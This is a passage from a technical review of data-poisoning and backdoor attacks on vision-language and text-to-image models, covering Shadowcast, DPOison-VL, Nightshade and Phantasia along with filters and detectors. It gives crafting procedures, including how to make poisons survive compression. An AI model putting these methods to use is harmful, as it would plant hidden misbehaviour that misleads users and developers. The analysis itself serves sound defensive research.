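The attacker in this test knew the encoder, unlike Nightshade's attacker when facing the filter. This supports the view that the mismatch between encoders protected the alignment model. However, the images in the preference attack had an average LPIPS distance of 0.22 to 0.23, about three times Nightshade's budget, so the larger change may account for part of the attack's success.

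Duan and colleagues also varied their budget from 2/255 to 32/255 at the same poison rate. The effect on the reward model peaked at 8/255. The distance between the poison's features and the target's fell sharply as the budget rose to about that point and then levelled off, so a larger budget did not strengthen the attack. In a small blind study, annotators flagged only one of 120 poisoned pairs as anomalous, although the LPIPS distance was above the level that Glaze's developers had called clearly visible in artwork.

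A filter built specifically for Nightshade detects the poison far better than an alignment model does. LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues trained on the output of protection tools, detected nearly all Nightshade images. The poison is therefore detectable, even though a standard caption check with an alignment model misses it.

### Later tests at other budgets

Lee and colleagues ran the closest thing to a budget sweep for Nightshade. They used the official code but replaced the LPIPS limit with an L-infinity cap, which they found made the perturbations more noticeable to people but the results more stable. They fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 images and averaged the results over eight pairs of concepts, such as cake and car.

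At 8/255, the attack worked easily on a model with the standard image encoder, even at low poison rates. In a second test, the researchers fixed the number of poison samples at 100 and raised the budget as far as 15/255, which they describe as clearly visible. They give the results only as plotted curves, and an L-infinity cap doesn't convert to LPIPS, so the results can't be used to estimate Nightshade's missing success rates at LPIPS budgets below 0.07.

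It does show how much changing the encoder can matter. The researchers hardened the standard encoder by repeatedly finding the perturbation within 8/255 that most damaged its reconstruction of an image, then training it to reconstruct the original from the perturbed version. An extra loss term kept its features for clean images close to the old ones, so that existing generators could still use them. Models with this encoder resisted Nightshade at every budget tested, including 15/255, nearly twice the limit used in hardening.

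Making the changes visible did not get the attack past the hardened encoder in this case. But the paper describes no attack that targets that encoder, and an attacker with access to it might find perturbations that work. The success measure is also loose. It counts any picture whose CLIP similarity to the prompt falls below 0.25, so a badly drawn cake can count as a success even if it looks nothing like a car.

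The hardening took about seven hours on four graphics cards and hardly affected ordinary use. On one standard image set, the PSNR of reconstructed pictures rose from 23.7 to 24.5 dB, but their LPIPS distance worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. A trainer can apply the hardening once instead of cleaning every image in a large dataset.

Duan and colleagues also ran Nightshade as a baseline on SD-XL and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024). They counted a picture as a success if it contained a concept the prompt had not requested, such as blood in a traffic accident. Across six such concepts, Nightshade's success rate ranged from 44% to 91% on SD-XL and from 52% to 94% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Clean models already produced the concept in up to 27% of pictures, so the poison did not cause every success.

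These figures are weak evidence about Nightshade at a small budget. The results table lists no perturbation budget for Nightshade, and the paper says the images in its supervised poisoning runs directly contain the target concept. A Nightshade image is supposed to contain that concept only in its features.

The same paper points to an obstacle other than image filtering. The researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that prompts about a joker produced images of Donald Trump, then gave the model preference training on clean data, and the attack's effect gradually faded. They showed this with only one pair of concepts and did not test whether a larger perturbation or more poison samples would have made the effect last.

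## Shadowcast: poisoning visual instruction tuning at 8/255

Shadowcast, a 2024 attack by Xu and colleagues, uses feature collision against models that answer questions about images, unlike Nightshade, which targets text-to-image models. It poisons the data used for visual instruction tuning, in which a developer fine-tunes a pretrained vision-language model on images paired with instructions and suitable answers.

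A typical model of this kind has three parts. An image encoder F turns the picture into features, a connector P translates them into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes an answer based on the translated features and the user's text. Training minimises

−log p(answer | P(F(image)), instruction),

which is small when the model considers the example's answer likely. Developers usually train only the connector and the language model, and leave the encoder frozen.

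Freezing the encoder helps the attacker. The connector and language model receive a picture only as F(image), so two pictures with the same features give them the same input. Training can't undo this collision, whereas it did in *Poison Frogs* when every layer was trained. Many developers also use public encoders, so an attacker can often craft poisons on the same encoder the victim will use.

### Making a Trump-to-Biden poison

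In the main example, the attacker wants the model to identify photographs of Trump as Biden. Biden is the destination concept and Trump the original one. The attacker:

1. Collects about 200 photographs of each man from an image search and removes unsuitable ones by hand.
2. Has a vision-language model describe each Biden photograph, then has a language model rewrite the description so that it names Joe Biden.
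3. Pairs each Biden photograph with a random photograph of Trump and alters the Biden photograph so that its features move towards Trump's.
4. Adds the altered photographs and their descriptions to the victim's training data.

The third step is ordinary feature collision with ε set to 8/255. The rewriting in step 2 makes each poison more effective, because an automatic caption might mention only a man in a suit at a podium, which would teach the model nothing about Biden. Nightshade chooses captions close in meaning to a single concept for a similar reason.

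Xu and colleagues ran projected gradient descent for 2,000 steps, changing each pixel value by 0.2/255 per step in the first half and 0.1/255 in the second. At the faster rate, a value can cross the permitted range in 80 steps, so 2,000 steps were more than enough to use the budget. Each image took 86 seconds on one workstation graphics card, or about 72 minutes for 50 poisons.

They tested four tasks:

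| Original concept | What the attacker wants the model to say | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | This is Joe Biden | Label attack |
| Check-engine light | This is a low-fuel light | Label attack |
| Hamburger and fries | This food is healthy | Persuasion attack |
| Children playing video games | This activity is good for physical health | Persuasion attack |

A persuasion attack teaches the model a misleading description instead of a wrong name. For the food task, the attack alters photographs of healthy meals so that their features resemble those of hamburgers, and pairs them with texts that praise the meals' vitamins and fibre.

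### How success rises with the number of poisons

The main victim was the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,500 clean image descriptions plus 5 to 200 poisons. They trained for one pass through the data in batches of 128, so a run with 50 poisons made only about 28 updates and averaged fewer than two poisons per batch.

Shadowcast then tested the poisoned models on 200 new photographs of each original concept, with questions such as "Who is this person?" A label attack succeeded if the answer named the destination concept and not the original. With 30 poisons, success exceeded 60% on both label tasks. With more than 50 poisons, it exceeded 95% for Trump-to-Biden and 80% for the warning lights. The attack also worked when the questions were reworded, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on two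 general benchmarks.

The video game results need a different baseline because LLaVA-1.5 trained only on clean data already described the games as good for physical health in about half of the test images. A 60% success rate on that task would therefore mean that the poison had changed roughly one answer in ten.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, a paper on detecting poisoned models, re-ran Shadowcast on LLaVA-1.5. They used the original poison rates and four pairs of concepts:

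| Poison rate | Number of poisons at that rate in the original | Success in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 5 | 16.2% |
| 0.28% | 10 | 21.9% |
| 0.57% | 20 | 48.8% |
| 0.86% | 30 | 73.4% |
| 1.42% | 50 | 81.4% |
| 2.85% | 100 | 88.3% |
| 4.28% | 150 | 95.2% |
| 5.71% | 200 | 94.5% |

Attack success rises by more than 50 points between 10 and 30 poisons, then by only about 20 points between 30 and 200. The poison may contribute little to the lowest success rates. If the re-run used the original tasks and scoring, the video-game task alone would add about 12 points to the average before any poisoning.

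The re-run by Ge and colleagues supports the original finding that a few dozen poisons are enough. However, they made two passes through the data in batches of 32, which gives more than seven times as many updates as the original runs, so the two sets of success rates are not directly comparable.

### One perturbation budget, and no test of whether people see it

All of the experiments in Shadowcast use a perturbation budget of 8/255. Attack success levels off at high poison rates, but we can't tell from this where it would level off as the budget changes. The attack might work almost as well at 4/255, or 8/255 might be only just enough. Xu and colleagues also don't report how close the poisons' features came to their targets, which would have given a hint about this.

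Shadowcast describes the poisons as visually indistinguishable from the original photographs and prints several pairs for comparison. In its human study, 11 participants rated the model's answers, only for the two persuasion tasks, on whether they supported the attacker's message, how coherent they were and how well they fitted the test image. The study did not test whether people could spot an altered training image.

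The study does support the claim that the answers could mislead users. They stayed coherent after poisoning, although those about junk food matched the images slightly less well. One example suggests why. When shown a hamburger and fries, a poisoned model praised the meal's fresh vegetables, including broccoli. It seems to have learned the contents of the healthy meals in the poison texts as well as the favourable verdict. Participants also agreed with GPT-3.5's automatic scoring of the persuasion attacks in 99% of cases.

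### Crafting on a different model

Xu and colleagues tested an attacker without access to the victim's encoder by crafting poisons on two other open models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and using them against LLaVA-1.5. The three models have different image encoders, connectors and language-model weights.

Xu and colleagues crafted poisons on a different model from the target, LLaVA-1.5, keeping the budget at 8/255. These poisons were less successful overall than those crafted on LLaVA-1.5, but adding more of them recovered some of the loss in most cases. An attacker can therefore partly compensate for using a different model by poisoning a larger share of the training data instead of changing each image more visibly.

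Junk food was the exception, because poisons crafted on MiniGPT-v2 did not become steadily more effective as their number grew, whereas those crafted on InstructBLIP did. Changing the surrogate helped when adding poisons did not, again with no increase in the perturbation budget. The reason is unclear, because the two surrogates differed in more than their encoders. InstructBLIP's training uses random resizing and cropping, so the researchers simulated these operations when crafting poisons on it, but they used no augmentation with MiniGPT-v2. This difference may account for some of InstructBLIP's advantage.

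The attack also worked with MiniGPT-v2 as the victim. Poisons crafted on that model exceeded 50% success with about 50 samples, and poisons crafted on LLaVA-1.5 were again less effective. Shadowcast did not test a larger budget or poisons crafted on several surrogates at once, the method that had raised success on unfamiliar image classifiers. The experiments therefore show how much a mismatched encoder reduces success at 8/255, but not how much extra perturbation would offset the loss.

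### Cropping and JPEG compression

Two further tests changed how the victim processed the images. In one, LLaVA-1.5's training randomly resized and cropped every image. Poisons crafted without accounting for these changes remained effective on all four tasks. When the attacker applied the same random operations during crafting, the attack became more successful at the same perturbation budget.

In *Witches' Brew*, by contrast, augmentation defeated most of the poisons that weren't crafted to withstand it. The frozen encoder may account for some of the difference, because further training can't undo a feature collision if the encoder doesn't change, although cropping can still weaken it. The attacks also differ in method, model and number of poisons, so the comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect.

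In the other test, the victim compressed every training image as a JPEG, and Shadowcast remained effective on three of the four tasks. Xu and colleagues don't state the compression quality, which matters because Anti-DreamBooth's protection was much weaker at quality 30 than at quality 70.

JPEG compression is hard to simulate during crafting because its rounding usually hides the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, leaving the optimiser with no useful gradient. Xu and colleagues replaced real JPEG compression with a smooth approximation whose output changes even when a pixel changes only slightly. Poisons crafted this way worked better after real compression in most cases, with the budget still at 8/255.

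The adapted poisons may be easier to see than the originals because changes that survive JPEG compression tend to be smoother. The researchers did not compare how visible the two versions are.

### A replication that failed completely

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, also tested Shadowcast at 8/255. The test used about 200 poisons, a poison rate of roughly 1%, to try to make models describe cars as bananas. The success rate was 0.0% on both LLaVA-1.5 and a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL.

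They attribute the failure to the choice of concepts. Xu and colleagues' label tasks swapped one politician for another and one dashboard light for another, whereas a car and a banana belong to different categories. Moving a banana's features to a car's might take a larger perturbation than 8/255 allows. The benchmark includes no run at a larger budget to test this.

Distance between concepts can't alone explain how well feature collision works in general. Nightshade worked easily at 8/255 on pairs such as cake and car, though on a different kind of encoder. Junk food and children playing video games also differ visibly from the concepts that replaced them, even if each pair shares a broad category.

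Competition from clean data is another possible explanation. The benchmark's training set had 20,000 clean examples from general collections of everyday scenes, where cars are common. For the car-to-banana task, its developers also kept clean examples of cars with correct answers, so that models poisoned with a hidden trigger would still describe ordinary cars correctly. Shadowcast uses no trigger and succeeds only if the model misdescribes ordinary cars. If the Shadowcast runs included those clean examples, they worked against the attack by teaching the model to describe cars correctly.

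The training setup was still vulnerable to some poisoning. An attack that blended a faint cartoon picture into the images made LLaVA-1.5 call cars bananas in 70.2% of cases. But that attack only needs the model to connect one repeated pattern with a word, which is easier than changing its response to every ordinary car.

Feature collision also does poorly at a later stage of training, when a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) reports success rates of 12.5%, 1.8% and 2.2% on three tasks.

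### Filtering the poisons before training

A developer can try to remove the poisons before training starts. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, compared four filters on Shadowcast:

| Filter | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0% | 5.18% |
| VDC | 14% | 23.41% |
| Detect-CLIP | 50% | 4.97% |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 7.39% |

Caption checks like CLIPScore also missed many Nightshade poisons. On Shadowcast, CLIPScore did worse than chance, since discarding 5% of the data at random would have caught about 5% of the poisons. This may be because the rewritten texts name the main subject so plainly that a poisoned pair can look like a better match than an ordinary one. VDC uses vision-language models to look for contradictions between picture and text, and a clean-label poison contains none that a person would notice.

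TraceGuard instead compares each example with the rest of the dataset. It uses a public CLIP model to find the ten examples with the most similar images and the ten with the most similar texts, then measures how much the two groups differ. It combines this with other measures, such as how often a phrase recurs, and removes the examples that rank as suspicious on several of them. The difference between the two groups was enough on its own to catch 90% of Shadowcast's poisons while also removing 5% of the clean data.

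Li and colleagues also made weaker versions of five attacks, including Shadowcast, while keeping the poison rate fixed. The stronger the attack, the easier its poisons were to distinguish from clean data. An attacker who raises the perturbation budget to strengthen an attack might therefore make the poisons easier to filter, even if people don't notice the larger change. This is a conjecture, because changing ε alone could affect detection differently.

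TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the data in clean datasets, and 20% in a clean dataset that mixed several sources. It also missed every poison from another attack, BadCLIP++, at all tested poison rates below 5%. Shadowcast does most of its damage below that rate, so a developer would want to know how TraceGuard performs with only 30 or 50 Shadowcast poisons.

### Checking the finished model

Someone who downloads a model may never see its training data. EntropyScan looks for signs of poisoning in the model itself, by comparing it with the official version from the original developer. It gives both models the same 200 clean pictures and records how the first layer of the language model spreads its attention over the parts of each picture. With p_j for the share of attention on part j, it computes

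H = 1 − Σ p_j²,

which is low when the attention concentrates on a few parts and high when it spreads out. The program then measures how far the suspect model's values stray from the official model's. It summarises the difference as an AUC, which is 0.5 if the two sets of deviations are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate perfectly, and flags the model at 0.8 or above.

EntropyScan detected 87.5% of the models poisoned with Shadowcast's label attacks and 93.8% of those poisoned with its persuasion attacks. It flagged none of the clean models that Ge and colleagues had fine-tuned with the same settings. Detection improved with the poison rate. The average AUC was 1.0 for models with 150 or more poison samples and 0.836 for those with 20, but it was below the threshold for those with 5 or 10, in which the attack rarely worked.

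The detection method does not examine the poisoned images, so making the perturbation less visible would not in itself hide the attack. Ge and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and adds a penalty during training to keep the model's attention close to normal. The strongest penalty lowered the AUC from 0.906 to 0.813, still above the threshold, and cut the attack's success from 80.9% to 70.3%. A Shadowcast attacker could not add this penalty, because doing so requires control of the training process and the attacker controls only the poisoned samples.

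## DPOison-VL: poisoning preference data at the same budget

Developers often follow instruction tuning with preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers to the same question about an image. The aim is often to stop it describing things that aren't in the picture. DPOison-VL, an attack that Jian and Yang published in October 2026, poisons this later stage. It keeps Shadowcast's perturbation budget of 8/255 but replaces feature collision with another objective, so comparing the two attacks shows how much the objective matters when ε stays the same.

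### Training on a chosen and a rejected answer

A preference example consists of an image, a question, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. People or other AI models choose the better answer, according to *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

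DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. Write p for the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and p_ref for the reference model's probability. The version for images, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) sets it out, compares how far each answer has moved from the reference:

m = log [p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)] − log [p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻)]

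Training then minimises

−log σ(βm),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to m. Jian and Yang use β = 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

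The loss for each pair depends only on the answers to that pair's image, but training changes weights that the model uses for every image. DPOison-VL exploits this to change the answers to other images.

### Correct preferences that teach a wrong answer

Suppose the attacker wants the model to call red cars blue. The poison is a photograph of a blue car with the question "What color is the car?" The chosen answer says the car is blue and the rejected answer says it is red, so anyone who checks the pair will agree with it. The attacker changes only the pixels, by at most 8 steps each, until training on this correct pair also makes the model more likely to call red cars blue.

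Jian and Yang tested this task and two others. One used Shadowcast's photographs to make the model identify Trump as Biden, and the other made it describe red traffic lights as green. The attacker had the victim's starting weights, which are public for these models, but could not change the rest of the training data. The attacker also supplied the answers and their ranking, so the attack does not meet NIST's definition of clean-label poisoning, even though the ranking is always correct.

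To measure progress, the attacker takes unaltered photographs of red cars and computes

T = average of [s(correct answer) − s(wrong answer)],

where s is the log-probability of an answer divided by its length. When T falls below zero, the model prefers the wrong answer on average.

Finding the best perturbation exactly would take a full DPO run for every candidate, the same difficulty that Anti-DreamBooth faced. Jian and Yang look only one training step ahead. Let g_T be the gradient of T with respect to the model's weights, and let g_c and g_p be the gradients of the DPO loss on the clean and poisoned examples. A training step of size η changes T by approximately

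−η ⟨g_T, g_c + g_p⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The attacker can influence only g_p, and therefore minimises

−⟨g_T, g_p⟩ / (‖g_T‖ ‖g_p‖) + λ Σ ‖δ_j‖₂², subject to ‖δ_j‖∞ ≤ 8/255 for every poison j.

The first term is the negative cosine similarity between the two gradients. If they point in the same direction, every step the victim takes to fit the poisons also lowers T. The second term, with weight λ, discourages unnecessary changes to the image. The method adapts the gradient matching that *Witches' Brew* used on classifiers. Projected gradient descent runs for 200 steps, starting from random noise within the budget.

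Feature collision uses only the encoder's output. The gradient also depends on the language model, the question and both answers, so the optimiser can search for changes that affect this particular preference.

The attacker then discards the weaker poisons. For one pair z, DPO moves the weights in the direction

b_z = ∇log p(y⁺) − ∇log p(y⁻),

and at the starting weights the pair's score is

ψ(z) = −(β/2) ⟨g_T, b_z⟩.

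A higher score means a training step on this pair lowers T more. Unlike the cosine, the score also accounts for how much the pair changes the model. Jian and Yang checked the score on the car task. After one training step, the highest-scoring candidates had lowered T the most, and the lowest-scoring ones had raised it.

The clean training set contained 12,283 preference pairs, so a poison rate of 2% means about 246 poisoned pairs and 5% means about 614. In the car task, the attacker made 1,090 candidate pairs from 232 photographs of blue cars, so the 614 poisoned pairs reused many photographs.

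### Six methods at matched poison rates

Jian and Yang compared DPOison-VL with simpler methods on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open vision-language model. Within each task, every poisoning method had the same poison rate, and those that altered images had the same default budget of 8/255. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Trump to Biden (2% poisoned) | Red car to blue (5%) | Red light to green (2%) |
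|---|---|---|---|
| Clean DPO training, no poisons | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient alignment, poisons picked at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| Gradient alignment, highest-scoring poisons (DPOison-VL) | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Swapped preferences on unaltered images | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Random noise had almost no effect, so neither the extra pairs nor the presence of noise explains the attack's success. Gradient alignment accounts for most of it, and selecting the best poisons adds 6 or 7 points.

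The bottom row gives a rough idea of how much a larger ε could add. That attack swaps the preferences, so an unaltered photograph of a red car has "blue" as the chosen answer and "red" as the rejected one. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could turn any blue-car poison into this pair by replacing all its pixels. DPOison-VL at 8/255 came within 4 points of the swapped preferences on two tasks and beat them by 2.5 points on the third. The swapped pairs aren't a strict upper limit, since an optimised image can do better, but they suggest that a larger budget would have added little in this setting.

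Changing the objective raised success on the traffic lights from 2.2% to 98.0%, so the objective can matter more than ε. Feature collision might also have improved with a larger budget. The paper doesn't vary ε, so these results can't show how large a budget it would have needed.

It's less clear why feature collision failed. Jian and Yang suggest that preferences between answers involve finer distinctions than classification labels do. But a perfect collision would give the language model nearly the same input as a photograph of a red car, and training on such pairs works, as the results with swapped preferences show. So the collision may have been incomplete at 8/255, or it may have matched the wrong features. The paper gives no feature distances that would settle this.

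Feature collision can work on preference data. Duan and colleagues used it with a perturbation budget of 8/255 to poison text-to-image models trained with DPO, and the poisoned models generated the attacker's concept in up to 96.88% of test images. One of their six concepts, cats in anime style, reached only 15.62% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which rarely generates flat cartoon cats even without poisoning.

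DPOison-VL's success rates also don't show how targeted the attack is. Jian and Yang measured clean accuracy on photographs of blue cars, for which the attacker's answer is correct. Accuracy was 97.8% after poisoning, compared with 90.0% after clean training. A model that called every car blue would score perfectly on both clean accuracy and attack success. Scores on two general question-answering benchmarks barely changed, which rules out broad damage, but a test on green or white cars would have been more informative.

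### Transfer from one small model to three others

Jian and Yang next trained three other models on poisons crafted on Qwen3-VL-2B. As a control, they trained each model on the same preference pairs with unaltered images, and success never exceeded 0.5%. With the altered images it was much higher:

| Victim | Trump to Biden | Red car to blue | Red light to green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% |
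| InternVL3.5-8B | 12.5% | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 20.5% | 15.5% | 59.0% |

The perturbations clearly transfer beyond the surrogate model to some extent. Qwen3-VL-8B was no more vulnerable than the InternVL models, although it belongs to the same family as the surrogate.

Comparing these figures with the 79.8%, 66.5% and 98.0% from the white-box test doesn't isolate the effect of not knowing the victim's model. The white-box figures come from poison rates of 2%, 5% and 2%, and the paper states no poison rate for the transfer test. Some victims may also be easier to poison than others. Poisons crafted for Qwen3-VL-8B itself made it call 86.0% of red cars blue at a 5% poison rate, well above the smaller model's 66.5%. Transfer very likely weakens the attack, since 15.0% is far below 86.0%, but the size of the loss is unknown.

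InternVL models tend to refuse to identify people, which also complicates their Trump-to-Biden results. Before DPO, InternVL3.5-8B named Biden in none of the test photographs of him. After poisoned training, it named him in 12.0% of his own photographs and 12.5% of Trump's. The low success rate therefore partly reflects refusals rather than a weak poison.

Jian and Yang did not try a larger ε on the unfamiliar models or craft poisons on several models at once. The transfer test therefore gives no evidence that attacking an unknown model requires a more visible perturbation.

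### Cropping, compression and the poison rate

Part of the theory in the paper describes how an attacker can trade the strength of each poison against the number of poisons. Let ψ_p be the average score of the poisons, ψ_c the average score of the clean examples and ρ the poison rate. Let κ be a threshold that depends on how strongly the model initially prefers the correct answer and on how training proceeds. If κ is larger than ψ_c, training is guaranteed to reverse the preference when

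ψ_p > κ and ρ > (κ − ψ_c) / (ψ_p − κ).

As an invented example, let κ = 1 and ψ_c = 0. Poisons with an average score of 51 then need a poison rate above 2%. If compression halves their score, the required rate roughly doubles, to 4.1%. If compression pushes the score below 1, no poison rate satisfies the condition, and the attacker needs stronger poisons, which they could get, for example, with a larger ε or a better objective.

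The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate training algorithm. Still, the condition helps interpret the preprocessing tests, in which Jian and Yang varied the poison rate from 1% to 8% and kept the perturbation budget fixed.

In the first test, each poisoned image was randomly resized or cropped before Qwen3-VL-2B was trained on it. The Trump-to-Biden attack reached about 90% success at a 3% poison rate, and the traffic-light attack reached a similar level at 4%. Without resizing or cropping, the traffic-light attack had reached 98.0% at 2%, so these changes roughly doubled the poison rate it needed for a similar result.

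JPEG compression separated the tasks more sharply. Trump-to-Biden still worked well at moderate poison rates, and the traffic-light attack recovered at higher ones. The car attack stayed weak even at the highest rates. Jian and Yang conclude that its perturbations are less robust to the loss of frequency detail. The car and traffic-light tasks both involve colour, so JPEG's reduced colour resolution doesn't readily explain the difference between them. The car attack was also the weakest before compression, when it needed a 5% poison rate to reach 66.5%, so it had less strength to lose. The paper doesn't give the compression quality, so this test is hard to compare with the JPEG tests on Shadowcast and Anti-DreamBooth.

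A higher poison rate also made the attack more effective against a more resistant model. On Shadowcast's junk-food task, DPOison-VL reached 97.0% on Qwen3-VL-2B with 2% of the pairs poisoned. On InternVL3.5-8B, it reached 48.5% at that rate and 73.5% at 5%.

In these tests, Jian and Yang compensated for obstacles only by raising the poison rate. They might have made the car attack work with a larger ε, or by simulating JPEG compression while crafting the poisons, as Xu and colleagues did for Shadowcast without changing the budget. The preprocessing was also artificial in that they cropped and compressed only the poisoned images. A real trainer wouldn't know which images were poisoned and would process the whole dataset.

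### Would a person notice the change?

Jian and Yang call the perturbations imperceptible and support this with measurements of the poisoned images. Besides PSNR and LPIPS, they report SSIM (structural similarity), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and equals 1 for identical images:

| Task | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump to Biden | 34.43 dB | 0.870 | 0.147 |
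| Red car to blue | 34.26 dB | 0.897 | 0.244 |
| Red light to green | 34.42 dB | 0.881 | 0.185 |

The PSNR figures add almost nothing to the stated budget, since random changes spread evenly between −8 and +8 steps would give 34.84 dB, within 0.6 dB of all three. However, they imply a typical change of nearly 5 steps, so the cap must be 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, not the 4 steps that "8/255" means in some other programs.

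The LPIPS values are less reassuring, at two to three and a half times Nightshade's budget of 0.07 and three to five times Glaze's 0.05. The car images exceed 0.2, a level that Glaze's developers called clearly visible in artwork. They have the best SSIM of the three sets but the worst LPIPS, so the two measures rank the sets differently by similarity to the originals.

The researchers also had a language model, GPT-6-luna, compare each poisoned image with its original and judge whether the meaning had survived. This is a sensible check that the poisons are clean-label, but an obviously altered image can still pass. For example, a picture of a blue car covered in visible speckle could pass because it still shows a blue car. In the paper's human evaluation, the researchers themselves judged the poisoned model's answers, but nobody judged the images.

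Studies of other attacks show why this gap matters. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people looked at bird photographs, some altered to fool classifiers. The participants, who had seen examples and knew what to look for, recognised most of the altered pictures at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found nearly the opposite at the same cap. Its participants also knew to look for changes, but they flagged only 27.4% of altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. In a second test, people saw a mix of images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and were asked to pick the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of one attack's images but only about 30% of those from each of the two least noticeable attacks. Visibility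 therefore depends heavily on a perturbation's pattern as well as its size, and neither study used DPOison-VL's patterns.

People who label data aren't usually looking for noise. The closest evidence on whether they notice it is the blind study by Duan and colleagues, whose poisoned images had a PSNR of 35 to 36 dB and LPIPS values similar to those of the car images. No annotator flagged more than 7.5% of the poisoned pairs, and the annotators preferred the poisoned image to a worse one in 91.67% of pairs, as the attack requires. Those images were AI-generated, and the noise may be easier or harder to see in real photographs. Jian and Yang didn't test whether people notice DPOison-VL's changes, but someone deciding whether a car is blue or red might well overlook them, while an inspector who suspects poisoning might not.

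DPOison-VL tested three filters that remove unusual images. The best caught 12.9% of the poisons when it discarded 10% of the images, barely better than discarding images at random. The other two caught about 1% or less, far below chance, which suggests that the poisons looked more typical than the clean images. One possible reason is that many poisons come from the same few hundred photographs and so resemble each other, whereas these filters look for images unlike the rest. If so, a search for near-duplicates might find them more easily, whatever the perturbation budget.

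## Backdoor poisons with faint or generated triggers

Shadowcast and DPOison-VL change a model's answers to ordinary photographs, whereas a backdoor affects only inputs that carry the attacker's trigger, which can be a patch or a faint pattern across the whole picture. A backdoor attacker therefore has to get altered images into both the training set and, later, the input of the finished model.

A perturbation budget can apply both in training, where it hides the poison from people who check the data, and in use, where it hides the trigger from anyone who looks at the input. The trigger also has to survive the developer's preprocessing of inputs. Compression during training may weaken a backdoor less than it weakens a feature collision, because if the developer compresses training images and later inputs in the same way, the model can learn the compressed version of the trigger.

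### Why a faint trigger can be enough

In the linear example, the encoder's weights stayed fixed, so ε had to be large enough to push a feature past a threshold. Backdoor training changes the weights, so the model can learn to react strongly to a faint pattern.

Suppose a trigger adds or subtracts ε at each of n pixel values, in the same pattern every time. A model that has learned the pattern can add up the pixel values with matching signs, so that the trigger contributes nε to the total. If the rest of the image varies at random with a typical size of σ, it contributes only about σ√n. The trigger stands out from that variation by a factor of

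ε√n / σ.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is 388, so with σ at 10 steps, a one-step trigger gives a factor ε√n/σ of about 39. A real trigger may have to be stronger, because photographs aren't random noise and training may not find the best way to detect the pattern. Even then, ε determines how reliably the model can tell triggered images from clean ones, whereas in attacks on a fixed encoder it limits how far the attacker can shift the encoder's output.

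In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) optimise both the trigger and the encoder. Their attacker publishes an altered image encoder that developers then build into vision-language models. Adding one faint pattern to any picture makes the encoder produce the features of an image the attacker chose. The attacker first optimises the pattern under an L-infinity cap, ε, with the encoder frozen, then trains the encoder to bring the features of triggered images closer to those of the chosen image. Liu and Zhang argue that an arbitrary trigger would require larger changes to the encoder, which are easier to detect. If so, an attacker with a smaller ε could still succeed, but would have to change the encoder more.

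This attack succeeded more than 99% of the time, but it requires the attacker to control the encoder's training. Two earlier attacks that only poisoned CLIP encoders' training data barely changed the features, raising the average similarity between triggered images and the target from 0.232 to at most 0.265.

### Phantasia: noise as the trigger

*Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) uses Gaussian noise as the trigger. The attacker trains the whole model and offers it for download, so no curator inspects the poisoned training images. The perturbation budget therefore matters for stealth only when someone adds the noise to an input.

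The noise makes the model answer a hidden question instead of the user's. In the main tests, when the noise was present, a request for a caption produced an advertising slogan inspired by the scene, and a question produced an answer about the picture's most prominent colours.

Tran and Nguyen cap the trigger's L-infinity norm at ε but never give the value of ε. They report no PSNR or LPIPS for the triggered images either, and they didn't vary the strength of the noise. These are the success rates at the one unknown setting:

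| Victim | Captioning (Flickr8k) | Visual questions (OKVQA) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 20.4% | 73.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 11.3% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA | 14.0% | 43.1% |

The captioning figures measure how closely the output matched a reference slogan. Two good slogans for the same picture can share few words, so the low figures don't mean that the trigger usually failed. A separate automatic check found that every triggered caption followed the hidden instruction.

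On BLIP, a patch trigger did about as well as the noise, with 20.2% on captions and 72.6% on questions. This suggests that the noise was already strong enough for the model to detect reliably, although the paper's text and results table describe the alternative triggers differently.

One defence test used STRIP-P, which blends a suspect image equally with other images and checks whether the model's output stays suspiciously constant. This blending halves the strength of the noise trigger. In a printed example, the model still wrote a slogan, "look through the glass and see the world in a new light", so the backdoor seems to have worked at half strength. Tran and Nguyen don't report how often this happened.

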